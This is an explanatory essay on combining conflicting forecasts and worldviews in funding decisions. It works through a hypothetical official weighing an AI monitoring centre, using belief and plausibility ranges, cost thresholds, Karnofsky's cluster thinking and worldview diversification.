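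When an analyst combines experts' estimates, it matters a lot whether the leftover share is ignorance or evidence against the claim. In Lohn's example, one independent expert is 15% confident of a catastrophe and another is 20% confident. If the rest is ignorance in both cases, their combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32%. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, the experts partly contradict each other, and the answer depends on the rule for handling conflict. Dempster's rule removes the conflicting share and scales up what remains, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

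| Meaning of the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Evidence against, but the analyst thinks each expert is 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Evidence against, but the analyst thinks each expert is 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

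The official could use the same method for A and B. If she treats each as 30% reliable, A's 90% becomes 0.27 for, 0.03 against and 0.7 ignorance, and B's 1% becomes 0.003, 0.297 and 0.7. Yager's rule then gives fully automated AI research by 2036 a belief of 19% and a plausibility of 76%. This range describes her position better than a single number would, because it shows that she has some evidence on each side and a great deal of ignorance.

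The method still relies on intuition. The 30% is another unvalidated judgment, and Lohn accepts that experts asked for belief and plausibility are still trying to "quantify the unknowable". Converting the combined shares for A and B into a probability gives about 45%, almost the same as the simple average of their forecasts, because neither calculation includes the base rate. High plausibility can also alarm people for the wrong reason, since an invented threat that nobody has investigated would have a belief of 0% and a plausibility of 100%. So the official should always ask for both numbers.

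### When an exact probability is unnecessary

The official needs a forecast because she has to decide what to pay for. Suppose a preparation is useful only if AI research is fully automated by 2036. It is worth buying, on average, if the probability of that event is above

threshold = cost of preparing / loss avoided if the event happens

The table uses invented costs for three programmes. Each would avoid a loss of $250 million, and her range is still 0.3% to 40%.

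| Programme | Cost | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train existing staff | $0.5 million | 0.2% | Buy, since the whole range is above the threshold |
| Build a monitoring centre | $20 million | 8% | Unclear, since the threshold is inside the range |
| Replace the agency's computer systems | $150 million | 60% | Do not buy, since the whole range is below the threshold |

She can train the staff without deciding whether A or B is right. Even B's 1% is five times the threshold, so both should support the training if they accept the costs. She can also turn down the new computer systems, although A would disagree.

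The thresholds depend on estimates of cost and loss that may be as uncertain as the forecast. If the monitoring centre would avoid a loss of $10 billion, its threshold falls to 0.2% and she should build it. Thresholds are least helpful for human extinction, because people disagree enormously about how to value the loss. If someone values it highly enough, even a tiny probability could justify almost any cost.

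Her range is too wide to settle whether the monitoring centre, as first described, is worthwhile, since it loses about $19 million on average at 0.3% and gains $80 million at 40%. In *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025), Anthony DiGiovanni argues against picking a best guess and following it in such cases. People can produce a number when pressed, even if the evidence doesn't support it over nearby numbers. He thinks an imprecise probability is often more honest, especially for effects on the far future, where one action may look better than another under some reasonable probabilities and worse under others.

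This is different from thinking that two options are equally good. If the official were sure that the probability was exactly 8%, she would be indifferent about the centre, and a subsidy of $1 million would make it the better choice. With her actual range, the subsidy changes the possible results to a loss of $18 million or a gain of $81 million, and she still can't tell which option is better.

She can leave the centre unbuilt without believing that the probability is below 8%. The usual reply is that she has to choose anyway, and that somebody with a probability below 8% would make the same choice. That is true, but she can choose for other reasons and say so. She can decline to build the centre because her budget is tight, or build it because she would regret a disaster more than a wasted $20 million. She might also pay $2 million for the designs now and decide about the rest after the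 trial at the end of 2028.

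## How can several conflicting perspectives be combined into one decision?

The official's range of probabilities does not settle whether she should build the monitoring centre, but she can also consider what her advisers think, how similar projects have turned out and whether she trusts the people who would run the centre. If these considerations conflict, she needs a way to weigh them against one another.

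In *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes two ways to combine conflicting perspectives into one decision. A sequence thinker builds one model of the decision, makes a best guess at each part and accepts whatever conclusion follows. A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several perspectives, works out which choice each one supports, and limits the influence of the less robust ones, meaning those whose conclusions are less likely to survive more information and better analysis.

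Both kinds of thinker can use the same calculations and the same other considerations, so the difference between them is not that one calculates and the other relies on gut feeling. Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to help people colonise space. Both thinkers estimate the lives saved per dollar, and both know that experts prefer the vaccination charity and that charities like it have a better record.

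The sequence thinker turns these considerations into discounts, which in Karnofsky's illustration divide the vaccination estimate by 4 and the space estimate by 8,000. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccination charity's, which can easily happen if the calculation counts everyone who might ever live in space. The cluster thinker counts the space calculation as one small point in that charity's favour, however large the result, because the calculation is so uncertain.

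### A choice between two projects

Suppose the official can spend $20 million on either the monitoring centre or better computer security for hospitals. A colleague makes a rough calculation that includes the chance of preventing a global catastrophe, and concludes that the centre would do 1,000 times as much good. But the official's advisers' opinions, the record of similar projects and the quality of the two teams each suggest that the hospital project is about twice as good. These three perspectives are more robust than the colleague's calculation.

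To choose by expected value, she might give the calculation a 10% chance of being right and assume that, if it is wrong, the hospital project is twice as good as the centre. If the hospital project is worth 1, the centre's expected value is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 0.5, or about 100. With a 1% chance, it is still about 10. She would choose the hospitals only if she gave the calculation less than about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being right.

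Karnofsky gives no fixed rule for limiting a perspective's influence. A simple rule would give one point for each doubling, so "twice as good" gets one point and "1,000 times as good" gets about ten. The official could then cap the uncertain calculation at two points.

| Perspective | Points for the centre, no cap | Points for the centre, with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague's calculation | +10 | +2 |
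| Advisers' opinions | −1 | −1 |
| Record of similar projects | −1 | −1 |
| Quality of the teams | −1 | −1 |
| Total | +7 | −1 |

The centre wins only without the cap. If the colleague finds an error and now thinks the centre is a million times better, the uncapped total rises to 17 but the capped total stays at −1.

Cluster thinkers often also require a more robust case for an action the stranger it is, which Karnofsky calls "regression to normality". One way to do this is to treat conventional wisdom as another perspective. That would probably give the hospitals another point, since improving their security is a fairly ordinary thing for a government to do.

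### Why limit an argument's influence?

Karnofsky worries that one bad estimate can ruin a long chain of reasoning. Robin Hanson listed ten conditions that together would make it worth signing up for cryonics, which is having your body frozen after death in the hope of being revived. He gave each condition a probability of 50% to 80%. At 65% each, the chance that all ten hold is about 1.3%. If the correct probability for one condition is 1 in 100,000, the chance falls to about 1 in 5 million. Leaving out a condition that unlikely would make the result just as wrong.

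Karnofsky expects such mistakes to make unusual plans look better than they are, because people overlook ways for a plan to fail. That seems right for a plan that needs every step to succeed. It is less convincing for estimates of danger, because people also overlook ways for a disaster to happen, and Carlsmith accepted that his six premises do not cover them all.

He also imagines a drunk person who has reasoned that jumping from a height would have excellent results. Discounting the conclusion may not help, because the drunk person would choose the discount with the same impaired judgment. A firm limit on what such reasoning can justify would be safer. Sober people can also overrate their reasoning, especially on subjects they know little about. An amateur who calculates that a share is worth ten times its price should usually doubt the calculation before doubting the market price.

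Karnofsky also argues that successful forecasting systems combine several models and avoid letting any one dominate. He quotes the forecaster Nate Silver, who wrote that group forecasts tend to be more accurate than individual ones and that he worries when his own forecasts differ radically from his competitors'.

The evidence on combining forecasts supports part of this. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, the median forecast was more accurate than a typical participant's. A median also limits the influence of extreme forecasts, since someone already above it cannot raise it by giving an even higher number. But Baron and colleagues found that group averages can be too cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of two imaginary forecasters, F and G, shows that accuracy scores barely penalise a method that handles rare events badly.

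Election forecasters can adjust their models using past elections. Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out in the comments on Karnofsky's post that people making decisions like these generally have no such data for the question as a whole. The official therefore has good evidence for consulting several perspectives, but much weaker evidence for capping the weight of the one that claims the highest stakes.

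### The 2011 argument about rough estimates

Karnofsky had already given a mathematical argument for caution in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He criticised people who rank charities by rough estimates of how much good a donation would do, without considering how reliable those estimates are. He did not object to maximising expected value if people calculate it properly.

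His example of a better method comes from the website BeerAdvocate, which added ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the site's average, to every beer's real ones. Under this rule, a beer with three five-star reviews scores 3.97, and a beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 ranks higher, at 4.70. The official could shrink A's forecast in the same way.

For charities, Karnofsky measured value in standard deviations above the average charity, which scores 0, and assumed that both charities' values and the errors in estimating them follow a bell curve. If an estimate is X and its error has a standard deviation of s, then

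adjusted value = X / (1 + s²)

Whether this produces a cap depends on how s changes as X grows. If a rough estimate's error is always as large as the estimate, the adjusted value is X / (1 + X²). This reaches a maximum of 0.5 when X is 1 and then falls, so a more impressive claim deserves less weight past that point. The philosopher Toby Ord doubted that errors grow so quickly, and suggested an error of half of X or the square root of X instead. The table compares these assumptions with an error that does not grow.

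| Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted value if X = 1 | If X = 10 | If X = 1,000 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 500 | None |
| Square root of X | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.999 | 1 |
| Half of X | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.004 | 1 |
| X | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.5 |

Karnofsky defends the last row in a follow-up post, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*. If the error always equals the estimate, the chance that the charity is really no better than average stays at 16%, however high the estimate. He thinks this is reasonable for back-of-the-envelope calculations, but it wouldn't be for a careful measurement, which can be precise even if the result is large.

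More evidence raises the limit. If k independent estimates are equally rough and all equal X, the highest possible adjusted value is half the square root of k. Four estimates raise it from 0.5 to 1, and a hundred raise it to 5. But if the estimates' errors have a correlation of 0.5, any number of them is worth less than two independent ones, so the limit stays below about 0.71. Karnofsky recommends checking a charity's claims from different angles, because further calculations would probably rely on the same data and simplifications.

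Critics objected to the bell curve. The researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that no amount of evidence could convince someone who believed in it that smallpox vaccination did hundreds of times more good than typical charity. Karnofsky agreed that the bell curve was unrealistic for quantities such as lives saved, but argued that other distributions also produce a limit, though often a higher one.

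*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, gives an example that doesn't use a bell curve. A project has a 50% chance of being worth 1 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of being worth 100, and is otherwise worthless. An analysis finds the right value half the time and otherwise picks one of the three values at random. If the result is 100, the project's expected value rises only from 0.51 to 0.54. If the initial chance of the project being worth 100 were instead 1 in 100, the same result would raise its expected value from 1.5 to about 4.4. How much the official should discount an extreme estimate therefore depends on how rare she thinks extreme successes are, which is again a base rate that nobody has measured.

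The mathematics is mainly useful for showing which assumptions someone has to accept to justify a cap. It is not independent support for Karnofsky's view, because he wrote that he was more confident in his intuitions than in the formal argument, and would probably still object to taking rough estimates literally if the argument failed.

*The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* describes a further problem with comparing many options. Suppose ten projects are equally good, and the official's estimates have independent errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of her ten estimates will be about 1.5 too high on average, so she will usually be disappointed by the project she picks. *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* explains that GiveWell mostly deals with this by adjusting its models' inputs sceptically, though not always consistently.

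### Where capping can go wrong

The way the official counts perspectives can decide the result. If her advisers based their opinion on the record of similar projects, those two perspectives are really one, and the capped total is 0 instead of −1. If her colleague produces a slightly different version of the calculation and she counts it separately, the total becomes +1 and the centre wins, even though she has learned almost nothing new.

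The cap may also be arbitrary. A cap of two points favours the hospitals, three gives a tie and four favours the centre, and nothing in the example shows which is right.

Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, replaces the fixed limit with a formula that gives each model less weight the more uncertain it is:

combined value = (e<sub>1</sub>/u<sub>1</sub>² + e<sub>2</sub>/u<sub>2</sub>²) / (1/u<sub>1</sub>² + 1/u<sub>2</sub>²)

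Here e is a model's estimate of an action's value, and u measures how much that estimate might change if someone improved the model. The philosopher Nick Beckstead tested the formula on two models, one with an estimate of 1,000 and an uncertainty of 10, and the other with an estimate of 10,000 and an uncertainty of 100. The combined value is 1,089, which Beckstead found too low because under the second model the value is almost certainly far above 1,000. If exactly one model is right and each is equally likely to be, the expected value is 5,500.

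Karnofsky thought 1,089 was defensible because he sees the models as different ways of looking at the same question, each with some useful information. Cotton-Barratt argued in an earlier comment that if two confident models give radically different answers, one is probably badly wrong. He advised going back to look for the mistake, which seems better than using either average.

Caps also make it easy to miss a true claim about very high stakes. Robert Wiblin, another commenter, imagined that a charity promoting space colonisation already had top marks for importance when scientists discovered that the universe was 10<sup>22</sup> times larger than anyone had thought. The charity's marks could not rise, so the discovery would change nothing. He suspected that cluster thinkers make fewer mistakes, but that their mistakes happen when the most is at stake. Karnofsky disagreed and thought ignoring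 such a discovery could be consistent with maximising expected value.

In the official's example, choosing the hospitals is better on average only if fewer than about 1 in 2,000 calculations like her colleague's are right. Karnofsky might well be correct that rough claims of this size are almost always mistaken. But nobody has a record of how often they come true, so the case for the cap also depends on an unvalidated judgment.

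Beckstead worried that several minor objections could outweigh one serious one. For example, someone might have to be rude, break company policy and look odd to avoid an uncertain risk of a nuclear meltdown. Karnofsky answered that a moderately certain argument can still matter a lot, and that only extremely uncertain ones should have little influence. His answer makes the method more sensible, but the official then has to decide which arguments are extremely uncertain.

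People can also use a collection of perspectives to avoid changing their minds. If someone refutes one of B's ten reasons, B can point to the other nine. Beckstead suggested that cluster thinkers re-examine their other reasons whenever one fails.

Some extreme comparisons come from treating the options unequally. Shulman noted that a huge difference may appear because someone counted the effects on future generations for one cause but not for the other. The official should therefore ask her colleague to estimate the hospital project's long-term effects too. If better-protected hospitals would also help the country get through a catastrophe, the centre's advantage might be much smaller than 1,000 to 1.

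### Discovery and final decisions

Karnofsky prefers cluster thinking for choosing between options, but thinks the world needs more sequence thinking overall. A chain of explicit steps can lead to a conclusion that conventional wisdom would never suggest, and other people can see which step they disagree with. In his experience, people who rely on sequence thinking often ask naive questions about a new subject but eventually understand it more deeply.

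He therefore recommends developing a promising strange idea, and even making a limited bet on it, before accepting that it is true. The bet should help people test and improve the idea without getting in the way of better ones. When he started GiveWell, he thought many of his own ideas were probably wrong but worth pursuing in this way.

Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016) describes how Holden Karnofsky's views on AI changed over several years. In 2007 he met people who worried that advanced AI might pursue goals that conflict with human values. He found the idea fascinating, but almost nobody with relevant expertise endorsed it. He assumed that the experts had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to state them. In 2012 he proposed a possible counterargument, that future AI could work as a tool that people consult, without acting on goals of its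 own.

Karnofsky then moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. Most seemed uninterested in the danger but had no particular reasons for dismissing it. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the danger. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, but the prominent researcher Stuart Russell agreed that the problem was real. Karnofsky found the criticisms he read unpersuasive, and he saw no AI researchers using his own argument about tools. By early 2015, after a conference on the subject, he had concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise.

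The experts' silence had been much weaker evidence than Karnofsky thought. Suppose experts ignore 90% of bad arguments and 30% of good ones. Their silence is then three times as likely if an argument is bad as if it is good. If they ignore 90% of all unfamiliar arguments, good or bad, their silence is no evidence either way. Karnofsky had effectively assumed something like the first pattern and later decided the second was closer to the truth.

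Open Philanthropy made risks from advanced AI a major priority in 2016 because the subject seemed important, neglected and reasonably tractable, as Karnofsky explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He had also come to expect powerful AI sooner. He has since joined the AI company Anthropic, and *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (80,000 Hours, 2025) reports that he thinks humanity is handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as it could.

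This history shows that someone can misjudge which perspectives are robust, though it doesn't prove that the danger is real. Karnofsky gave so much weight to experts' silence that it delayed his interest in AI for years. He could change his mind without abandoning cluster thinking because several perspectives had moved in the same direction. He now treats a lack of expert endorsement as weaker evidence against an idea, and is willing to spend more time investigating ideas that sound strange.

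### Hearing both A and B

A's forecast supports building the monitoring centre, and B's supports not building it. Nobody has validated either forecast, so the official should not let either one settle the matter. A limit on their influence should apply both to claims of enormous stakes and to claims of tiny probabilities. A's opinion should not automatically count a million times as much because A adds that the centre might save humanity, nor should B gain a veto by lowering the probability from 1% to one in a billion.

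She also has perspectives that depend less on what happens by 2036. Karnofsky supports taking precautions against the most threatening risks people can think of, even without precise estimates. That gives her a reason to do something. If similar government projects have often gone over budget, she also has a reason to start small. Paying $2 million for the centre's designs, which she was already considering, fits both reasons better than building the centre now or dropping the idea.

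She could also decide in advance what would make her build it. *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* describes Karnofsky's work on a similar approach to AI risks, which combines early warning signs with commitments to have protections ready by the time those signs appear. Her trial at the end of 2028 could provide such a sign. If AI systems succeed in it, B's estimate rises to 7.5%. If the original $20 million includes the designs, only $18 million remains to be spent by then, and the threshold for building the centre falls from 8% to 7.2%. Both A's and B's figures would then be high enough to justify building it.

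If the systems fail, A's estimate will still be 72% and B's will be 0.2%, so their forecasts will still conflict. But the official will also have a measured result, which will count against the centre.

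## Should resources be divided among worldviews that cannot be reconciled?

A and B may still disagree after the 2028 trial, and not only about the forecast. Suppose A trusts arguments about how AI works and cares deeply about people who will live centuries from now, while B trusts historical patterns and cares mainly about people alive today. Evidence about AI may never settle those differences. Instead of merging the two views, the official could give each a share of her budget.

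Holden Karnofsky calls dividing resources among worldviews "worldview diversification". His *Worldview Diversification* (2016) defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs, perhaps impossible to evaluate, that favour a certain kind of giving. A worldview can combine views about facts, morality and how to handle uncertainty. Karnofsky's organisation, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025), put substantial money behind each worldview it found highly plausible, without promising equal amounts.

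### Why not back the best guess?

Karnofsky takes the case against splitting resources seriously. In 2016 his organisation's figures implied that a malaria charity could save a year of human life for about $100, and that campaigns against cages could provide the equivalent of a year of hen's life for about one cent. The campaigns therefore do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a hen's year matters as much as a human's, and none if hens don't matter. The two options are about equally good only within a narrow range of values in between, so one is probably far better than the other, and a funder who wants to do the most good on average should back its best guess. Investors spread their money partly to avoid ruin, but a funder whose grants fail faces nothing like bankruptcy.

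His main answer is that each extra dollar achieves less as a field gets more funding. He guessed that in areas such as farm animal welfare or risks from AI, spending ten times as much would achieve only about twice as much.

Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good under the best one and 1 unit under each of the others. Giving everything to the best one achieves 10 units, while an even split achieves 14. If spending ten times as much under any worldview always doubles the good done, the ideal split gives the best worldview about 53% of the money and achieves 15.7 units.

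The argument fails if one worldview's opportunities are orders of magnitude better than the others'. It is also weak where returns hardly diminish, as with cash transfers to the world's poorest people. Karnofsky did not recommend diversifying to someone who gives $100,000 a year, because that is too little to exhaust the best opportunities in any field.

### The allocation formula

The official can calculate a split if she is willing to measure both views on one scale. For each view, let w be its credence (the probability that it is right) multiplied by its stakes (how much good the money can do if it is right). If a share x of the budget goes to A's view and returns are proportional to spending, the expected good is

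w<sub>1</sub>x + w<sub>2</sub>(1 − x)

Every dollar moved to the view with the larger w raises this total by the same amount, so that view should get the whole budget, however small its lead. If returns are logarithmic, each doubling of the money adds the same amount of good, and the expected good is

w<sub>1</sub> log x + w<sub>2</sub> log(1 − x)

An extra dollar for A's view now adds good in proportion to w<sub>1</sub>/x, and an extra dollar for B's in proportion to w<sub>2</sub>/(1 − x). The best split makes these equal, which happens when

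x = w<sub>1</sub> / (w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>)

The table gives the best share for the view with the larger w, including under Karnofsky's guess about returns.

| Ratio of the larger w to the smaller | Proportional returns | Logarithmic returns | Ten times the money, twice the good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any split is equally good | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 100% | 67% | 73% |
| 5 | 100% | 83% | 91% |
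| 1,000 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.995% |

Suppose the official has $10 million for research. A wants to study how people could supervise AI systems that do research by themselves, and B wants to study the mistakes that today's systems make in hospitals and courts. If the two views have equal credence and equal stakes, and returns are logarithmic, each programme gets $5 million. If A claims stakes 1,000 times as large because supervising such systems could protect all future generations, B's programme gets about $10,000. Even if the official thought B's view nine times as likely to be right as A's, A's programme would still get 99.1% of the money.

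Diminishing returns therefore justify a substantial split only between views for which credence times stakes is similar. The official's decision to measure both views' stakes on one scale matters far more than the exact shape of the returns curve.

### One scale or two?

A 2018 update from Open Philanthropy shows how much can depend on the choice of scale. It compares people who give chickens at least 1% of the moral weight of humans with people who give them none. In a simplified version with one invented figure, there is a 50% chance that a chicken counts 1% as much as a human and a 50% chance that it counts a billionth as much. A dollar can improve either 1,000 years of chicken life or 1/500 of a year of human life.

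If the unit is a year of human life, a year of chicken life is worth about 0.5% of a unit on average. A dollar spent on chickens does 5 units of good, 2,500 times as much as a dollar spent on humans. If the unit is a year of chicken life, a year of human life is worth either 100 units or a billion, which averages about 500 million. A dollar spent on humans does about a million units of good, 1,000 times as much as a dollar spent on chickens. Both calculations use the same credences, and neither shows which unit is right.

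Karnofsky found the human scale more intuitive but saw no clear principle for preferring it. Choosing a scale for A and B could be just as hard if A measured good in centuries of civilisation and B in lives improved this decade.

The views may also differ about method. B may reject speculative calculations about the far future altogether. If the official answers B with an expected-value calculation dominated by one speculative number, she assumes that A's method is right. Open Philanthropy called this approach "question-begging" in its own case.

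Karnofsky also worried about missing exceptional opportunities. In one of his hypothetical examples, a $1 million treatment for a rare disease would do about 1,000 times as much good per dollar as other good projects for humans. On the human scale above, it would still do less than half as much good as spending the money on chickens, so a funder who used that scale would turn it down. Karnofsky saw a strong intuitive case for funding it anyway.

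### Fairness, options and learning

If two worldviews cannot be measured on a common scale, the official can think of them as two people with different values and ask what would be fair. Karnofsky imagines people making an agreement before they know how much money each will have. Suppose ten people each care about a different cause, and one person, chosen at random, will inherit a fortune. They could agree that the heir will divide it equally among the ten causes.

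On Karnofsky's curve, the heir's cause would achieve half of what it could with the whole fortune, and so would each of the other nine causes, which would otherwise achieve nothing. The agreement therefore guarantees each person half of the full result instead of a one in ten chance of all of it, which is five times as good on average.

This argument is much stronger for disagreements about values than for disagreements about facts. If A cares more than B about future generations, a fair-minded official might give each of them some of the resources. But AI research either will or won't run without people by 2036, and fairness doesn't require her to fund a mistaken forecast. She should separate the two kinds of disagreement as far as she can, and use probabilities for the factual part.

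Splitting the budget also makes it easier for her to change course later. If she funds only A's programme and the 2028 trial goes badly for A, she will have no staff who know B's subject. Karnofsky expected his organisation's views to change over ten years and wanted it to have people ready in several fields when they did.

Funding several programmes also tests a funder's judgment better than funding one. If a funder backs ten unrelated long shots, each with a 20% chance of success, there is an 89% chance that at least one succeeds, so ten failures would be a sign that the funder chooses badly. Karnofsky noted that his organisation's bets had some reasoning in common, which weakens the test. For the official, B's programme has the advantage that she can check its results within a year or two.

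### What Coefficient Giving does now

In 2018 Open Philanthropy planned to divide its money into buckets, each with its own standard for judging grants. It expected at least half to go to improving the long-term future and about 10% to "straightforward charity", which meant helping people in ways that need no speculative reasoning. It called an equal split between worldviews "blunt and unprincipled", though useful as a starting point. It preferred to consider credence, stakes and how good each worldview's opportunities were. In one of its examples, a worldview has 20% credence and stakes 1,000 times those of its rival. Credence alone would give that worldview 20% of the money, while a logarithmic formula that also counts stakes would give it 99.6%. Open Philanthropy expected to settle somewhere between such extremes.

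*Worldview Diversification*, Coefficient Giving's current account of the approach, lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. Coefficient Giving generally divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall. It accepts that this won't do the most good by any single standard, and it doesn't claim to have "a precise formula".

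Coefficient Giving does use a common scale within a worldview. It wants the last dollar it gives through GiveWell to do about as much good as the last dollar of its other global health spending (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). In July it raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion.

GiveWell reported that, before the increase, its recommendations were likely to make up a little over 10% of Coefficient Giving's 2026 grants. The increase would have raised this to about 40% if the rest of the budget had stayed the same, but the real figure will probably be lower because other budgets are growing too. Coefficient Giving described the increase as a one-off and attributed it mainly to the money it expects donors to give in future. It did not mention greater confidence in the worldview. The share it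 gives each worldview therefore depends on timing and funding as well as credence.

Its leaders don't fully agree about what diversification adds. The chief executive, Alexander Berger, thinks the GiveWell grants diversify its giving a little further, because they are safer and have more evidence behind them than its policy and research grants. A colleague thinks the cost-effectiveness comparison already accounts for those advantages. Outsiders may struggle to judge how the organisation divides its funding overall because, according to a commenter on *Eric Dalva’s quick takes*, it now publishes only selected grants.

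Other funders also divide money between causes. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, runs a fund that splits donations among global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks.

### Trades that both sides prefer

Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, explains a flaw in fixed shares. If a funder gives each cause a set amount every year, the relative value it places on the causes changes with the opportunities available. Another way of spending the money may then be better by every worldview's own standard.

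For example, suppose the official gives A's and B's programmes $5 million each per year for two years. In the first year, A's best projects do 3 units of good per million dollars by A's standards, and B's do 1 unit by B's standards. In the second year, the figures are reversed. Each programme achieves 5 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 20 units. If A's programme took all $10 million in the first year and B's took all of it in the second, each would achieve 30 units. A and B would both prefer this to the even split, and neither has to say how many of A's units equal one of B's.

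This kind of trade suits A and B because they disagree about timing. A thinks there may be little time before AI systems take over AI research, so A wants money early. B sees no such deadline and might accept less now in return for more later. But B needs to trust that the money will still be there, which is a serious worry if a new government could cancel the programme. Sempere also warns that finding such improvements would probably take more work to estimate and compare what each cause achieves.

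A and B could also make the later budget depend on the 2028 trial. Open Philanthropy described a similar deal, in which work on the long-term future gets more money if the risk of civilisation collapsing turns out to be high and less if it is low. Suppose A's programme gets $9 million of the 2029 budget if the trial succeeds and $3 million if it fails, and B's programme gets the rest. A thinks success has a 75% chance, so A expects $7.5 million for A's programme. B thinks the chance is 10.7%, so B expects about $6.4 million for B's programme. Both prefer this deal to a guaranteed $5 million.

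The swap between years makes both programmes more productive if their estimates of the projects are right, whereas the second deal is partly a bet. A and B together expect $13.9 million from a budget of $10 million, so they can't both be right about their chances. The deal may still be a good one, because it sends more money to A's programme if automation looks closer.

### Bargaining and a parliament of delegates

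Negotiation can also set the shares themselves. A standard rule, proposed by the mathematician John Nash, chooses the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. With each side's gain weighted by credence c, and with stakes s, this means maximising

c<sub>1</sub> log(s<sub>1</sub>x) + c<sub>2</sub> log(s<sub>2</sub>(1 − x))

This assumes that gains are proportional to money and that both sides get nothing if they fail to agree. Multiplying s<sub>1</sub> by 1,000 only adds a constant to the total, so the best x is c<sub>1</sub> / (c<sub>1</sub> + c<sub>2</sub>), which is the earlier logarithmic formula without the stakes. A can no longer take B's money by claiming enormous stakes, but A also gets nothing extra if the stakes really are enormous.

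The result also depends on what happens if negotiations fail. If last year's budget would continue, the worldviews that did well last year can hold out for better terms, regardless of whether they are right. *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* makes a similar objection to exchange rates that worldviews negotiate, calling them "dangling" because they depend on arbitrary features of the world.

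In a parliament of delegates, the official would give each worldview seats in proportion to its credence and imagine the delegates debating and voting. On a single question decided by majority vote, 55 delegates would defeat 45, so the smaller group would have no influence. When there are many questions, the groups can trade votes. For example, B's delegates might support A's research budget in return for lighter rules on hospital software. The method suits a government that makes many decisions at once, but the official has to imagine the bargaining herself and could easily imagine the result she wanted.

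Some people favour separate budgets because they distrust any central calculation. *The train to crazy town* contrasts diversification with weighing every theory's stakes by its credibility, which can lead a funder to put everything into one option. It suggests that such weighing may suit an ideal reasoner but is too risky for real people. Berger, quoted in *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification*, says that a cause's internal logic can be compelling and "a little bit totalizing", and that a funder might not be ready to commit everything to it.

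### Are the shares and the worldviews arbitrary?

Intuition sets most of the shares. Karnofsky justified allocating 10% to straightforward charity by saying that less than 1% felt clearly too small and more than half felt clearly too large. An official who did the same would be using her own unvalidated judgment to divide money between A's and B's.

The best reply is that a wrong share often does little harm. Suppose two programmes are equally good and, in each, ten times the money achieves twice as much. A 70/30 split then achieves 98% as much as an even one, a 90/10 split achieves 90%, and giving everything to one programme achieves only 62%. The reply doesn't help if one programme is 1,000 times better, because an even split would then achieve almost a fifth less than giving that programme the whole budget.

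People can also choose the list of worldviews to get the answer they want. In 2018 Open Philanthropy considered four possible worldviews, which combined a focus on the near or long term with concern for humans alone or all animals. Equal shares would have given the two long-term worldviews half the money. It then decided it could treat those two as one because their practical implications were so similar, which would have cut the long-term share to a third. This did no harm because the organisation didn't use equal shares. The list has also changed since then. Science funding was a separate practical goal in 2018, but scientific and technological progress is now a worldview.

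Dividing money in proportion to credence removes part of this problem. If A's view has a credence of 50% and someone splits it into automation by 2030 and automation between 2031 and 2036, the two versions still total 50%. The official could also ask A and B to agree on the list of views before she sets any shares. She would still have to decide which views belong on it.

### When the choice cannot be divided

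A research budget is easy to divide. Coefficient Giving spent $157 million on technical AI safety in 2025, across more than 200 grants (*2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026). But a government deciding whether a company may release a new AI model can't apply one worldview's rule to half of the model and another's to the other half.

It could toss a coin, which would give A and B equal chances but guarantee that one of them got the result they most feared. A better approach is to look for a rule that does tolerably well under both views. The table shows invented scores from A and B for four possible rules, where 0 is the worst and 100 is the best.

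| Rule | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 0 | 100 |
| Release to approved customers, without monitoring | 20 | 40 |
| Release to approved customers, with monitoring and a review after six months | 70 | 75 |
| No release | 100 | 0 |

A coin toss between full release and no release would give each of them 50 on average. Monitored release is better for both than the coin toss, but unmonitored release to approved customers is worse for both, even though it looks like a compromise. The official therefore can't just pick any option between full release and no release.

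One bargaining rule that Open Philanthropy considered, minimax relative concession, makes the largest sacrifice as small as possible. Each side's sacrifice is the share of its possible gain that it gives up. Under monitored release, A gives up 30% and B gives up 25%. Under each of the other rules, at least one side gives up 80% or more.

The scores rest on an unstated judgment about stakes, because they treat the gap between A's worst and best results as equal to B's. At equal credence, preventing release has the highest expected value if A's gap is more than 2.5 times as large as B's, and full release does if B's gap is more than 2.8 times as large as A's. A middle option therefore maximises expected value only when the stakes are fairly similar. Outside that range, the official can justify choosing it only with the argument from fairness or the claim that the stakes can't be compared.

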